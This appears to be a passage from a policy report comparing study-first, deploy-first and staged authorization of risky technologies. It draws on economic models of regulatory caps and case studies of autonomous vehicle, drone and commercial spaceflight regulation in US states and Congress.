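Examples are rare partly because governments have asked for reviews without deciding what they are for. Bennear and Wiener observe in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* (2021) that every US president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing regulations, and that progress has been slow. They blame the slow progress partly on a mismatch between the goals of the reviews and the institutions that carry them out. The goal might be to check whether a rule is still relevant, to improve it, or to produce lessons for future rules. In 2019, they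 had argued for adaptive regulation, which regulators revise as they learn.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

Two recent papers in economic theory examine what form staged permission should take when the company knows more than the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, assume that a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and that a company chooses how far to develop or deploy it. Each step is irreversible. The company learns privately as it goes, and the regulator doesn't know what, if anything, the company will learn, or how fast. On the same evidence, the company would go at least as far as the regulator would, perhaps because it bears only part of the harm.

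In the two-period example, the company might lose 10 if the technology is unsafe, while society as a whole loses 30. The company then gains on average whenever it thinks the chance of safety is above 50%, but society gains only above 75%. If the company's confidence rises steadily from 55% to 65%, it gets good news at every step and keeps expanding, even though society loses on average throughout. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. It is a realistic danger when harms are rare and extreme, because every month without a catastrophe is mildly encouraging.

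Their solution is a fixed fee and a quota. Once the company has paid the fee, it can continue development up to the quota at no extra charge. They prove that no other system of taxes, subsidies or limits gives the regulator a better worst-case result, whatever the company learns.

The argument is that below the limit, the company can be left to stop when it receives bad news. Since it is less cautious than the regulator, any news bad enough to stop it would also have persuaded the regulator to stop. A tax that rose with each step could make the company stop at the wrong time. At the limit, the company has to stop however optimistic it is, which protects the public when that optimism is weak. Without a limit, the worst-case loss can grow indefinitely with the scale of the technology, and in the paper's examples a constant tax on each unit of development doesn't prevent this.

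If the regulator also learns, the best limit rises as the regulator becomes more confident that the technology is safe and falls as the regulator becomes more worried. In a November 2025 version of the paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo use this result to answer Sam Altman's argument that gradual release lets companies learn from experience. They reply that learning does not by itself make the public safer, because a little private learning can encourage a company to take risks it would not have taken if it had learned nothing.

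The 2024 paper mostly treats learning as a result of development. In *Technology Speed Limits*, from June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo add learning by waiting, and the regulator caps the scale that a technology may reach by each date. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly and had only its own information. The company may go more slowly than the cap allows, but not faster.

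That paper's first theorem is that this cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever extra information the company has and however little of the harm it bears. A company that holds back can still stay small if bad news arrives later, and because the company is less cautious than the public, its restraint benefits the public too. The second theorem is that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the moving cap is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. That matters in politics because companies may expand or hold back strategically if they expect the rules to change in response.

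A cap can be valuable even when early use is irreversible. In the two-period example, suppose that legislators allow 10% of full use in the first period, and that this use is irreversible but enough to reveal any harm. The policy is then worth 7.6, compared with 8 for a perfect study in advance and 4 for full irreversible deployment.

Both papers make the demanding assumption that the regulator can observe the scale of the technology and enforce the limit. The limit depends only on what the regulator knows, so a company with strong evidence of safety may have to stop because the regulator cannot tell its confidence from weak optimism. The proofs would also not apply to a company that was more cautious than the regulator, as one facing very heavy liability might be. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that planning for the worst case is not "always—or even often!—a good guide to policy", although they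 think it suits risky technologies. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They also think the 2023 call by public figures to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal. A cap set too low would have prevented some of that learning.

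### Slow approvals, routine renewals and narrow studies

The strongest practical objection to studying first is that the study may be late. In the two-period example, a law that bars use until the study is finished is worth 8 if the study takes one period and nothing if it takes two. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people the technology would have helped.

Study-first rules can also give too much power to a small group of experts. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge thought that technical experts tend to be too optimistic and to serve the large organizations that commission their work. The "Kehoe problem", in which a few experts dominate a field, is named after a scientist who dominated research on lead in the environment in the 1930s. The exposure limit based on Kehoe's results was wrong. A study like that before authorization can be worse than an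 acknowledged gap in knowledge, because it makes a dangerous product look officially safe. Collingridge's remedy was to expect experts to disagree and to open their work to criticism, which requires letting outsiders see the data.

Laboratory studies may miss harms that depend on how people behave, as Gans argues about AI in schools. If a study before deployment had only a 50% chance of detecting an unsafe technology, waiting for it would be worth 5 in the example, barely more than deploying irreversibly. If some harms appear only through use, a small trial would be more informative about them than a longer laboratory study.

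Staged permission has a different weakness in that renewal can become routine. By the sunset date, companies have invested in the service and customers rely on it, so a vote against renewal means taking it away from them. This is another instance of Collingridge's dilemma. McCray and colleagues provide indirect but discouraging evidence. Six of the initiatives they rejected were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and they could not confirm that agencies had kept any of these promises. Limiting the number of users before the renewal date should make refusal easier, which is a reason to combine a sunset clause with a cap on scale.

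Later adjustment also does not help when a single mistake cannot be undone. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Making Good Use of Adaptive Management* advises natural resource managers against an adaptive approach when there is only one decision to make or when the outcome is irreversible. A cap on scale reduces this problem if harm grows with the number of users, but does little if the first release is enough to cause a disaster.

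### What divides the three positions

The disagreement is partly about whether authorities will act on what studies find. People who want to deploy first usually assume that somebody will stop a technology that proves harmful. Supporters of studying first think authorities are more likely to refuse permission than to withdraw it. In a staged system, the law specifies in advance how the findings will affect permission. All three approaches lose most of their value if nobody acts on the evidence.

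The three approaches also differ in where the evidence comes from and who can see it. Studying first works best for harms that researchers can find without widespread use. Deploying first produces more evidence, but much of it may stay in company records. Staged permission depends most directly on the regulator's access to data, because the regulator cannot adjust limits in response to facts that only the company knows.

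The remaining difference is whether people can undo the harm. If they can, they may learn a lot from early use with little lasting harm. If each additional user adds permanent harm, a cap on users keeps the damage small while people learn. If the first use could cause an irreversible catastrophe, only evidence gathered beforehand can help.

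## Autonomous vehicles: did the commissioned reports limit deployment?

Self-driving cars are close to the best case for authorizing a technology first and studying it afterwards, because a crash harms a few people and a regulator can order a fleet off the road. Florida, Michigan and the District of Columbia ordered reports on the cars while letting companies test them. California relied on permits from a state agency, and its legislature tried to require a study before authorization only in 2024, for heavy trucks.

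### Florida

Florida's 2012 law set separate rules for licensed drivers and for companies testing self-driving cars, according to the Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2012). The rules for drivers were looser because the law treated whoever switched on the self-driving system as the car's operator, even if that person was somewhere else. Companies testing the technology needed insurance and, except on a closed course, a human operator in the car who could intervene. An ordinary owner could apparently operate the car on public roads without being in it, while a trained tester could not, but this had little practical effect because nobody could yet buy such a car.

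The Department of Highway Safety and Motor Vehicles filed its seven-page report on February 10, 2014, two days before the deadline. According to *An attempt to control what controls itself*, the department compared Florida's law with eight recommendations to the states from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety agency. Florida met four of them. The department wrote that "detailed policies and regulations may not be feasible at this time" and proposed no change.

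Florida's department gave little attention to other states' precautions. Nevada required two licensed drivers in each test car, and both Nevada and Michigan required special license plates, red in Nevada's case, so that people nearby could recognize the vehicles. The department said Florida already had more than 200 specialty plates, so another might not be noticed. It also interpreted the 2012 law as permitting only testing, and did not discuss the broader permission legislators had granted, which let any licensed driver operate a self-driving car.

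The department also had little evidence to study. When the legislature debated the subject in January 2012, Senate staff could cite about 140,000 miles of Google test drives in California, of which just over 1,000 were entirely autonomous. The department had no power to demand test results from companies, so a longer report would probably have added only more comparison of statutes.

Soon after receiving the report, the legislature also allowed research organizations linked to accredited educational institutions to test autonomous vehicles. In 2016 it removed all the testing conditions, including the requirement for a person in the car, and allowed video entertainment to play in view of the driver's seat while a car drives itself. *An attempt to control what controls itself* claims that both NHTSA and the Florida report had advised states to move more slowly, and that little new research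 preceded the 2016 changes. If so, legislators ignored the cautious part of the report, which was easier to do because the department had made no recommendations.

SB 1768, the rejected study-only bill, would have required almost the same report. According to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2012), the same department would have had to submit it by February 1, 2014, eleven days earlier than under the enacted law. But the bill set no terms for using the cars, so companies could have gone on testing them with no special insurance and no rule about who had to be inside. For four years, the enacted law restricted testing more than the study-only bill would have, because of the conditions it attached to using the cars and not because of the study.

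Nevada's 2011 law, passed a year before Florida's, told the motor vehicle department to write rules on insurance, minimum safety standards and permitted test areas. A car had to meet the requirements before it could use the state's highways, so a slow department would have delayed deployment, whereas in Florida it would have delayed only the report.

### Michigan

Michigan provides better evidence than Florida that legislators feared losing companies to other states. A staff analysis for the Michigan Legislature records the argument that manufacturers and suppliers were already going to California, Florida or Nevada to test, at an estimated cost of $124,000 for each vehicle they sent. Supporters also argued that simulations lacked the variety of real roads, and that small technology companies had no way to test in Michigan. At the time, only vehicle manufacturers could get the special plates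 for testing on public roads, so other companies needed a manufacturer as a partner.

The 2013 act opened testing to technology companies and prohibited every other use of a vehicle in automatic mode. Someone had to be in the vehicle and able to take control immediately. The act permitted less than Florida's law did, although a violation was only a civil infraction, usually with a maximum fine of $100.

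The act also required the Michigan Department of Transportation to report by February 1, 2016, nearly two years after the testing rules took effect. The department had to consult the Secretary of State and experts from large and small companies in the car and automation industries. It did not have to consult safety researchers, police or insurers. In asking the department to recommend any further action necessary for "continued safe testing", the legislature assumed that testing would continue. As in Florida, the department had to pay for the work from its existing budget, and the law attached no consequence to the findings.

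On May 25, 2016, less than four months after the report was due, senators introduced a package of bills to expand the permission. The main bill passed the Senate by 36 votes to 0 in September and the House by 105 to 2 in November, according to MichiganVotes' *2016 Senate Bill 996 / Public Act 333* (2016), and the governor signed it in December. The package removed the requirement for a person in the vehicle. The MichiganVotes summary does not mention the department's report, but it is brief and might have left the report out even if legislators had relied on it.

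Michigan's report was only advisory, and legislators chose to loosen the law. If the department recommended that change, its report helped speed up deployment. The 2013 act could have made the report binding by requiring a person in every autonomous vehicle until the department had reported how often those people needed to take over and had set a standard for removing them.

### California

California's legislature allowed testing of autonomous vehicles in 2012 and left the details to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) dates the rules for testing with a driver to 2014 and those for driverless testing and driverless commercial service to April 2018. A company needs the DMV's approval before operating at any of these stages. In Florida after 2016, by contrast,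 companies could put the cars on the road without any testing requirement.

Under the permit system, the DMV could withdraw permission without a new law, a power the report-writing departments in Florida and Michigan lacked. Until 2026 its only formal measures against a company that broke the rules were suspension and revocation, and it took action against only two companies. The first was Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. The company later got its permit back on condition that a safety driver was in the car.

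The second was Cruise. Officials in San Francisco had been warning about driverless cars for months before the company's most serious crash. In January 2023 the county's transportation authority asked the California Public Utilities Commission, which must also approve robotaxi services, to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout the city. The authority cited emergency calls about self-driving cars that drove erratically or blocked traffic, sometimes for hours. In August the commission allowed Cruise to expand to round-the-clock commercial service. Within days, Cruise cars obstructed emergency responders, froze at intersections and collided with a firetruck. The DMV considered a full suspension too drastic and persuaded the company to halve its fleet.

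The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits only after October 2, 2023, when one of the company's cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet. By then, Cruise had also been accused of misrepresenting the crash by pausing a video before the dragging began. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the robotaxi service.

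No mandated study played a part in the DMV's decision. San Francisco's complaints were the closest thing to one, and the commission let Cruise expand despite them. The DMV acted because of an accident and an alleged attempt to hide part of it. It could act only because it already had the legal power, whereas a legislature that had granted permission by statute would have needed to pass another law.

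The legislature tried to put a study first in 2024, with a bill on self-driving vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more. DMV rules already barred vehicles of that size from driverless testing. The final text of AB 2286, in the California Legislature's *Vehicles* (2024), would have required a trained human safety operator in every such vehicle until four things had happened:

1. The DMV reported on the vehicles' performance and their effects on public safety and jobs, and recommended whether to keep, change or drop the human operator. The report was due by January 1, 2030, or five years after testing began, whichever was later.
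2. The legislature held an oversight hearing.
3. At least a year passed after the hearing.
4. The legislature and the governor expressly authorized driverless operation.

No driverless truck could therefore have received a deployment permit much before 2031. The DMV's recommendation would have been advisory, and even a favorable report would not have lifted the ban without a new law. The ban would also have continued if the DMV never issued a report. The bill required the report only if the legislature funded it, so legislators who opposed driverless trucks could have kept them off the road indefinitely by withholding the money.

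The evidence would also have been incomplete with a safety operator in every truck. The DMV could have learned how often operators had to take over, but not how the trucks performed without them. Learning that would have required a stage with nobody on board, perhaps on a few routes.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The DMV had published draft rules on August 30, 2024, the day after the bill's final vote. Its final rules of April 28, 2026 allowed heavy trucks, with or without a human on board. Before starting commercial service, a company must test its trucks for 500,000 miles with a driver and then another 500,000 without one. At least 100,000 miles of each stage must be in California. For ordinary cars, a company needs only 50,000 miles with a driver before it can apply to remove the driver. Trucks carrying hazardous materials, bulk liquids or oversized loads remain prohibited, and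 other heavy trucks must mostly avoid local streets with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less.

This is authorization in stages, but the mileage requirement is a weak test of safety. Based on the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers, a truck ten times as dangerous as an average human-driven vehicle would still have about a 95% chance of covering 500,000 miles without killing anyone. The requirement should expose trucks that fail often, but it cannot show that they have as few fatal crashes as human drivers.

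The DMV's new powers may therefore be more useful than the mileage threshold. The department can now reduce a company's fleet, service area or hours, or require a person in the vehicle. In 2023, before it had these powers, it had to negotiate such a reduction with Cruise. A restriction now ends only after the company submits data showing that it has fixed the problem. If the DMV bases its restrictions on the data it collects, evidence will change what a company may do without anyone first having to hold a vote or be killed.

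California has also tightened its rules in response to incidents. After complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials, the legislature passed a law in 2024 that required companies to maintain an emergency telephone line and let officials order vehicles out of an area. During a power failure in the city on December 20, 2025, Waymo cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and one emergency dispatcher who called the company waited on hold for 53 minutes. Since July 2026 companies have had to answer such calls within 30 seconds. The 2024 law also lets police issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, but it specifies no penalty, and the Assembly's staff found it unclear what the DMV would do with the notices.

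On June 8, 2026, six weeks after the DMV finished the rules, the Assembly held a hearing that covered driverless trucks. AB 2286 would have required a hearing at least a year before the first deployment permit.

### Washington, D.C.

In the District of Columbia, the absence of a mandated report held up deployment. The District first authorized self-driving cars in 2012. A 2020 law made the District Department of Transportation (DDOT) responsible for testing and opened the possibility of testing without a driver (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy*). The District's code gave DDOT three tasks (D.C. Law Library, *§ 50–2351. Definitions*).

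| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Study the effects of self-driving cars on the District | July 1, 2019 | Published in April 2020 |
| Recommend how to accommodate their deployment safely | October 1, 2022 | Research report in April 2026, without recommendations |
| Write rules for testing permits | None | Drafts in January 2022 and November 2024, but no final rules by July 2026 |

The first study's remit included parking revenue, congestion, jobs and cyclist safety. DDOT concluded that self-driving cars would increase the total distance driven in the District, according to DC Government's *Autonomous Vehicles Working Group*, and recommended incentives for shared rides and other forms of transport. The testing law the District's council passed that December contained no such incentives.

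The second report was also advisory. The law did not penalize DDOT for being late or prevent the council from legislating without the report. The delay had an effect only because companies needed further permission to start a commercial service and one politician decided to wait for the report.

That politician was Charles Allen, who chairs the council's transportation committee. In July 2025, Councilmember Kenyan McDuffie introduced a bill to legalize driverless services, and Allen refused to hold a hearing until DDOT delivered its report. Masley, who supports legalization, points out in his detailed account, *What's blocking Waymo in DC and how can we fix it?*, that the refusal was Allen's political choice and gave DDOT a veto over the council's timetable. Allen argued that it was unsafe to authorize driverless cars without the department's analysis, and that residents should not be "treated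 like test subjects". In December 2025, Axios' *Why D.C. hasn't greenlit Waymo and other robotaxis* reported that DDOT had promised the report for that fall, then postponed it to the new year without setting a date.

In June 2024, 20 months after the deadline, DDOT was still choosing consultants for the study. Congress then froze nearly $1 billion of the District's local funds in March 2025. UrbanTurf's *DC Moves Forward on Self-Driving Taxi Study* attributes part of the delay to the resulting budget gap, but the study was already 29 months late when the freeze began. Stephanie Dock, who manages DDOT's program for self-driving vehicles, said in 2025 that the study was delayed because a report recommending legislation needs many signatures and because the industry was changing faster than the department could write rules.

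The council had some advice, but it was general. In November 2021 a working group of District agencies had sent the mayor its *Recommendations for the Implementation of the Autonomous Vehicles Testing Program*, which also covered near-term deployment. The group recommended, for example, that companies show their test cars could detect pedestrians of all kinds, and that the District encourage electric fleets. The council still had no detailed plan for licensing a commercial service.

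The lack of permits was an obstacle, as was the missing report. A company needed a DDOT permit to test without a person in the car, and DDOT never opened applications. When Waymo and others arrived to test in 2024, the council adopted an interim rule requiring someone in every vehicle, ready to take over, until the permits became available. It made the rule permanent in 2025. DDOT could have finished the permit rules without its report or a new law. Because it did not, the District's cautious default stayed in force, and Waymo could not have begun driverless testing even if Allen had held his hearing.

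DDOT finally published a report on April 15, 2026. Buckley and colleagues, the consultants who wrote the 150-page document, labeled it an interim report. It reviewed other places' rules and earlier research but made no recommendations, although the 2020 law had asked for them. DDOT (2026) promised a second report for that summer, covering legislation and implementation. The mayor's office told Axios that the second report would include recommendations for legislation (*D.C. to release major robotaxi study this summer*).

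The District gave up nearly a year and a half of possible progress without adding much to what its consultants already knew. They did most of their research between July and December 2024, before Waymo expanded to many more cities, and DDOT released the results about sixteen months later. The wait could have been valuable, since the District could learn from San Francisco and Phoenix with little effort. Allen had told a local television station that he did not mind other cities going first, so that the District could see what worked.

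Allen introduced his own bill in May 2026 without waiting for the second report, and held a hearing on it on July 13. In testimony dated July 22, *Comment on the Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026*, Pombo (2026) still treated the April document as DDOT's response to the 2020 law and complained that it lacked specific recommendations. The report was more than three years late, but Allen's insistence on seeing it had blocked a bill for about ten months, from McDuffie's proposal to Allen's own.

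Allen's first version set a $1 million application fee, a $5 million permit fee and a limit of 200 vehicles per fleet, and it banned paid rides until 2028, according to *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026). The *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026) also ordered another study, requiring DDOT and two other agencies to report on how the cars affected taxi and rideshare work. Companies and business groups supported the bill but objected to the cap, the fees and the delay in paid service. Labor unions and rideshare drivers mostly opposed it over safety and possible job losses.

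DDOT's record influenced the debate over the bill's default rules. Pombo, a research fellow at a think tank that supports deployment, asked the council to make testing and commercial service presumptively legal if DDOT again failed to create a permit process on time. The revised bill of November 2026 went partway toward this. An application for driverless testing or commercial service would have counted as approved if DDOT missed the deadline for deciding on it (Rogers 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*). Delays at DDOT kept the cars off the road under existing law, but under this provision a delay would have let them on, perhaps before anyone had finished checking whether they were safe.

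To offset that risk, the revised bill would have limited each company to 200 vehicles and the whole District to 800. Only a new law could have raised the cap, whereas the first version had let DDOT raise it by regulation. Companies would also have needed at least 90 days and 75,000 miles of driverless testing in the District before applying for commercial service. For privately owned self-driving cars, the bill replaced the original rules with a DDOT study due by 2028. Rogers estimated that paid service would be unlikely to start before 2028 even if the council passed the bill that year.

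The bill died in Allen's own committee on November 12, 2026 (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*), so the council never voted on it. By then the dispute was largely about employment. Janeese Lewis George, a councilmember and the presumptive next mayor, had said in a statement that it was irresponsible to rush legalization during a "jobs crisis" (Prince Of Petworth, 2026, *JLG*). The 2020 law called for DDOT to study only how to deploy the cars safely, so even a complete report would not have answered her objection.

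The missing report delayed legislation, but it probably did not cause the bill's defeat. An earlier report might have brought the bill to a vote before the mayoral campaign made robotaxis a political issue, though nobody can know whether the bill would have passed. The delay also limited deployment without producing evidence about whether the cars were dangerous. If driverless cars would have been as safe in the District as Waymo's record elsewhere suggests, residents lost some of that safety benefit while they waited.

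### Congress

The federal government regulates how vehicles are designed and built, while states regulate how people use them. This division works poorly when a car's equipment does the driving. In 2026 Congress considered national rules in the SELF DRIVE Act and in a surface transportation bill, but in August Fischer and Reinstein still described a federal framework as only a possibility.

In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a program called AV STEP to evaluate vehicles with automated driving systems, and that July it sent Congress a report on its research and rulemaking. Neither the proposal nor the report changes what companies may do until the agency or Congress acts further.

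A national law could also make some state studies irrelevant. Federal safety standards already override state laws that obstruct them, and Congress could go further by taking decisions about driverless operation away from the states. A state that had made deployment wait for a report might then lose the power to enforce that condition before the report was finished. The companies have particular reason to care about the District, because members of Congress travel on its streets. Dock remarked in 2025 that a company hoping to persuade Congress to reduce oversight had "better not be screwing up their travel on a daily basis".

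## Drones and commercial spaceflight: studies ordered while Congress pressed for use

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the design and use of aircraft, including drones, and licenses private space launches, so these technologies avoid the split between state and federal power that complicates the rules for self-driving cars. Congress decided it wanted more flights by drones and by private spacecraft that carry people, and then ordered studies of both.

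### A deadline that came before the evidence

In February 2012 Congress told the government to plan how to "safely accelerate the integration" of civilian drones into US airspace and to complete that integration by September 30, 2015. *H.R. 658* gave the FAA 180 days to set up a program at six test ranges. It also required the agency to issue a rule for drones under 55 pounds and to carry out "all safety studies necessary to support the integration". Congress assumed in that wording that integration would go ahead, just as Michigan assumed that testing would continue when it requested advice on "continued safe testing".

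Congress set the deadline for integrating drones into ordinary airspace without waiting for the main study's findings. The FAA had to use the test ranges to verify that drones were safe before letting them in. But the test program was to run until February 2017, and the report on it was due 90 days later, more than 19 months after the deadline. FAA staff could still have used results as they came in.

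Congress went further with model aircraft, barring the FAA from making rules for those flown for fun, as long as owners followed a national club's safety guidelines and kept clear of crewed aircraft. It repealed that ban in 2018.

Unlike drivers in Florida, commercial drone operators needed the FAA's approval to fly, so the FAA's late rule held deployment back. The agency missed the August 2012 deadline for the test ranges and then the 2015 deadline for integration. The Transportation Department's inspector general had predicted in June 2014 that it would miss the second deadline, Vegetable Growers News (2015) reported. He cited "significant technological barriers", including detection and the lack of standard air traffic procedures. A lawyer for news photographers complained of a "glacial pace", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

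Drones flew commercially in the meantime because the 2012 act let the transportation secretary approve low-risk ones before the rules were ready. By October 2015 the FAA had granted more than 1,700 exemptions to commercial operators. The small-drone rule would have been due by August 2014 if the government's plan had reached Congress on time, but the FAA finished it in 2016. According to the aviation news service AIN (2026), the rule allowed flights in daylight and within the operator's sight, and kept drones below 400 feet and away from bystanders. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the agency amended the rule in 2021 to allow some flights over people and at night.

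### A study of how to streamline approval

In July 2016, Congress ordered a study of how the FAA might use "probabilistic assessments of risks" to "streamline the integration" of drones. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 114–190* (2016) assigned the study to the National Academies, which advise the government on science, and set a one-year deadline.

A probabilistic assessment estimates the probability of each step toward an accident and multiplies the probabilities. Suppose a drone falls from the sky once in 10,000 flight hours, one fall in 1,000 over farmland hits somebody, and one person in ten who is hit dies. Flights over farmland would then cause one death per 100 million hours. Over a crowded street, where one fall in ten might hit somebody, the figure would be one death per million hours. Regulators can use the method to decide where to be strict, but only if the estimates are good.

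The FAA and the National Academies agreed to widen the question to cover other ways of assessing risk. The committee that wrote the resulting report, *Assessing the Risks of Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018), met three times and heard presentations from the FAA, academics and industry. It was still writing in January 2018, six months after the deadline. It relied on testimony and existing research, and complained that the young industry had produced little flight data. It recommended changes to how the FAA assessed risk and approved flights, but not to drone regulations.

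The committee concluded that "fear of making a mistake" had made the FAA "overly conservative" too often, especially about drones. It gave several reasons:

- **Incentives.** The agency often rewarded staff for avoiding risk, and they could fear for their careers if they accepted even a tiny new one.
- **Missing benefits.** The FAA counted the danger that a drone added to the airspace but not the danger it removed elsewhere, for example when it inspected a cell tower that a person would otherwise climb.
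- **Subjective judgments.** Staff rated risks by opinion instead of calculation, so the process was "not repeatable and not predictable".
- **A circular demand for data.** The FAA asked for more and more evidence about drones while refusing many of the flights that could have produced it.

The committee wanted officials to ask of each application, "How can we approve this?" and to explain any refusal, including what would change the decision. It recommended allowing flights that reduced danger to society overall, even if they added some danger in the air. For the lowest-risk flights, it proposed that operators buy insurance instead of undergoing a separate risk analysis.

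Other recommendations were closer to authorization in stages. The National Academies committee asked the FAA to attach restrictions to early approvals and loosen or tighten them as flight data accumulated. The committee also wanted operators to contribute a minimum set of safety data to a central repository within a year. Contributions would be voluntary, so operators with bad records could have declined to contribute.

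### Did the question decide the answer?

The mandate's wording favored the conclusion. Congress asked how a technique could speed up integration, not how often drones crashed or whether the FAA was already approving them too quickly. The committee could have answered that the technique would not help, but it had little opportunity to recommend slowing down.

The people the committee consulted probably pushed in the same direction. Its summary names Google, Boeing, Airbus, the drone company PrecisionHawk, an insurance representative, the US Navy and the German space agency, but no pilots' union and no group speaking for people on the ground.

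Elsewhere in the 2016 act, Congress did ask about danger, telling the FAA and NASA to test or model what happens when drones hit the windshields, engines and wings of crewed aircraft. But that research had its own report, and Congress did not ask anyone to weigh the collision results against the case for faster approval.

Although the question was leading, there is a good argument that the FAA was too cautious. Some people inside the agency told the committee that actual approvals did not reflect the risk-based approach FAA executives described in public. Their criticism is harder to dismiss as lobbying than the same complaint from a drone maker. The committee also pointed out that the FAA had based its standards on passenger deaths, although drones carry no passengers. Airlines already accept the risk of flying among birds, which sometimes bring down aircraft.

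The circular demand for data is the strongest part of the case. A light drone over farmland is close to the small, reversible trial that Gans and Collingridge would favor, because the worst likely accident is minor and the FAA can withdraw permission the next day. Refusing such flights avoids little harm and keeps anyone from learning from them.

The committee lacked the data to show how overcautious the FAA had been. It would have needed estimates of the accidents that the FAA's refusals had prevented and the lives that more drones would have saved. Its conclusion is convincing for light drones in empty places, but much less certain for large drones or for flights that share the sky with small airplanes.

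### From the 2018 study to the rule for longer flights

In October 2018, Congress passed another FAA act, which required the agency to set up a process for accepting "risk-based consensus safety standards" for small drones, according to the U.S. Code. The act also included a provision on "streamlined, risk-based operational approval" for university drones. This language resembles the committee's, but that is weak evidence that the study influenced the act, because both appeared in the same year.

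The FAA meanwhile ran a series of trials, using a method it calls "phased, incremental" in *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. A pilot program lasted from 2017 to 2020, and a further program ended in 2025. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) reports that a follow-on phase will examine flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders.

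The main unfinished task is a rule for flights beyond the operator's sight, which companies need for deliveries and for inspecting long pipelines. The FAA began work on the rule more than four years before it published a proposal, according to FLYING Magazine's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. In May 2024, Congress gave the agency four months to propose the rule and 16 months after publishing the proposal to finish it. The provision in the U.S. Code's *Transportation* title requires the rule to set acceptable levels of risk. A companion section gave the FAA 180 days to develop a method to determine those levels, according to DroneLife (2024).

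The 2018 recommendations centered on acceptable levels of risk, so the study may have had some influence after six years. But the drone industry also wanted easier approvals, and Congress had favored faster integration since 2012. The FAA may also have changed its practice without a new law. An industry representative told DroneLife that the agency deserved "a lot of credit" for "great progress on waivers", which exempt individual companies from some of the standard rules.

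The FAA published its proposal in August 2025, almost 11 months late. It then missed the February 1, 2026 deadline that President Trump had set by executive order. The legal deadline for the final version was December 7. On December 3, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the White House's regulatory reviewers had had that version since July 10.

The proposal's most disputed clause would require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position to yield to a drone in some circumstances, though not, for example, when taking off or landing at an airport. The trade site DroneXL (2026) blames the delay on this clause rather than on a slow bureaucracy. The FAA reopened public comment on the clause in January 2026. GAO later found gaps in the agency's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would communicate and avoid collisions.

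GAO's warning was advisory, and there is no evidence that it delayed the rule. But the dispute suggests that some of the FAA's caution is justified. A collision with a drone can kill the pilot of a small airplane, and the argument about birds and background risk does not settle whether the airplane or the drone should give way.

The committee had wanted new rules within three years that would make waivers largely unnecessary. In August 2026, eight years after the study, most commercial drones still needed an individual waiver to fly beyond the operator's sight, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. Although the study supported what Congress wanted, the agency had not finished a difficult rule.

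### A ban on safety rules for people in spacecraft

In December 2004 Congress barred the FAA for eight years from making most rules to protect people aboard commercial spacecraft. The FAA could still protect people on the ground, license launches, and set training and medical standards for crews. Officials call the ban a "learning period".

Passengers fly at their own risk. Before taking their money, a company must tell them in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. It must also describe the vehicle's safety record, and passengers must give written consent.

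The ban has one main exception, set out in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* title. The FAA may restrict a design or practice that has seriously injured or killed someone on a licensed or permitted flight, or that contributed to an event with a high risk of doing so. Even if a study proved that a hatch would fail, the FAA could not use this power until the hatch had contributed to such an accident or near miss.

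The FAA has had one clear opportunity to use the exception, when Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up during a 2014 test flight, killing one pilot and injuring another. The agency issued no new rules, and the federal accident investigators did not recommend any. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025), the breakup was the only catastrophic failure in 36 suborbital flights, a rate of 2.78%, and orbital flights had no catastrophic failures.

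That record is too short to show much. The Congressional Research Service counted 51 commercial human spaceflights by May 2025, about 15 of them orbital. A spacecraft that failed catastrophically once in ten flights would have about a one-in-five chance of completing 15 without a disaster. NASA requires the private spacecraft that carry its astronauts to have an estimated risk of losing the crew no higher than 1 in 270. Confirming that figure from experience would take about 810 flights without a loss, by the method Kalra and Paddock used for cars. At the pace of 2021 to mid-2024, that many flights would take about a century.

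### Reports on readiness, and eight extensions

Congress extended the ban in 2012 and twice in 2015, the second time until October 2023. With that extension it ordered a series of reports on whether the industry and the government were ready for regulation.

| Subject of the report | Due | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of readiness for a new safety framework | August 2016 | October 2017 |
| Activities that a new framework should cover | March 2018 and March 2022 | February 2019 and September 2023 |
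| Progress on voluntary industry standards | Every 30 months from December 2016 to December 2021 | 2017, January 2022 and December 2022 |
| Independent review of readiness | December 2022 | April 2023 |

The FAA's first report made the later ones hard to act on. It listed signs of readiness, such as whether insurers would cover flights and whether companies shared safety data, but set no thresholds, so no amount of evidence would have obliged anyone to conclude that the industry was ready. The FAA explained that it wanted to give Congress "maximum flexibility". RAND, which carried out the independent review, objected that nobody could make a scientifically valid assessment with such loosely defined measures.

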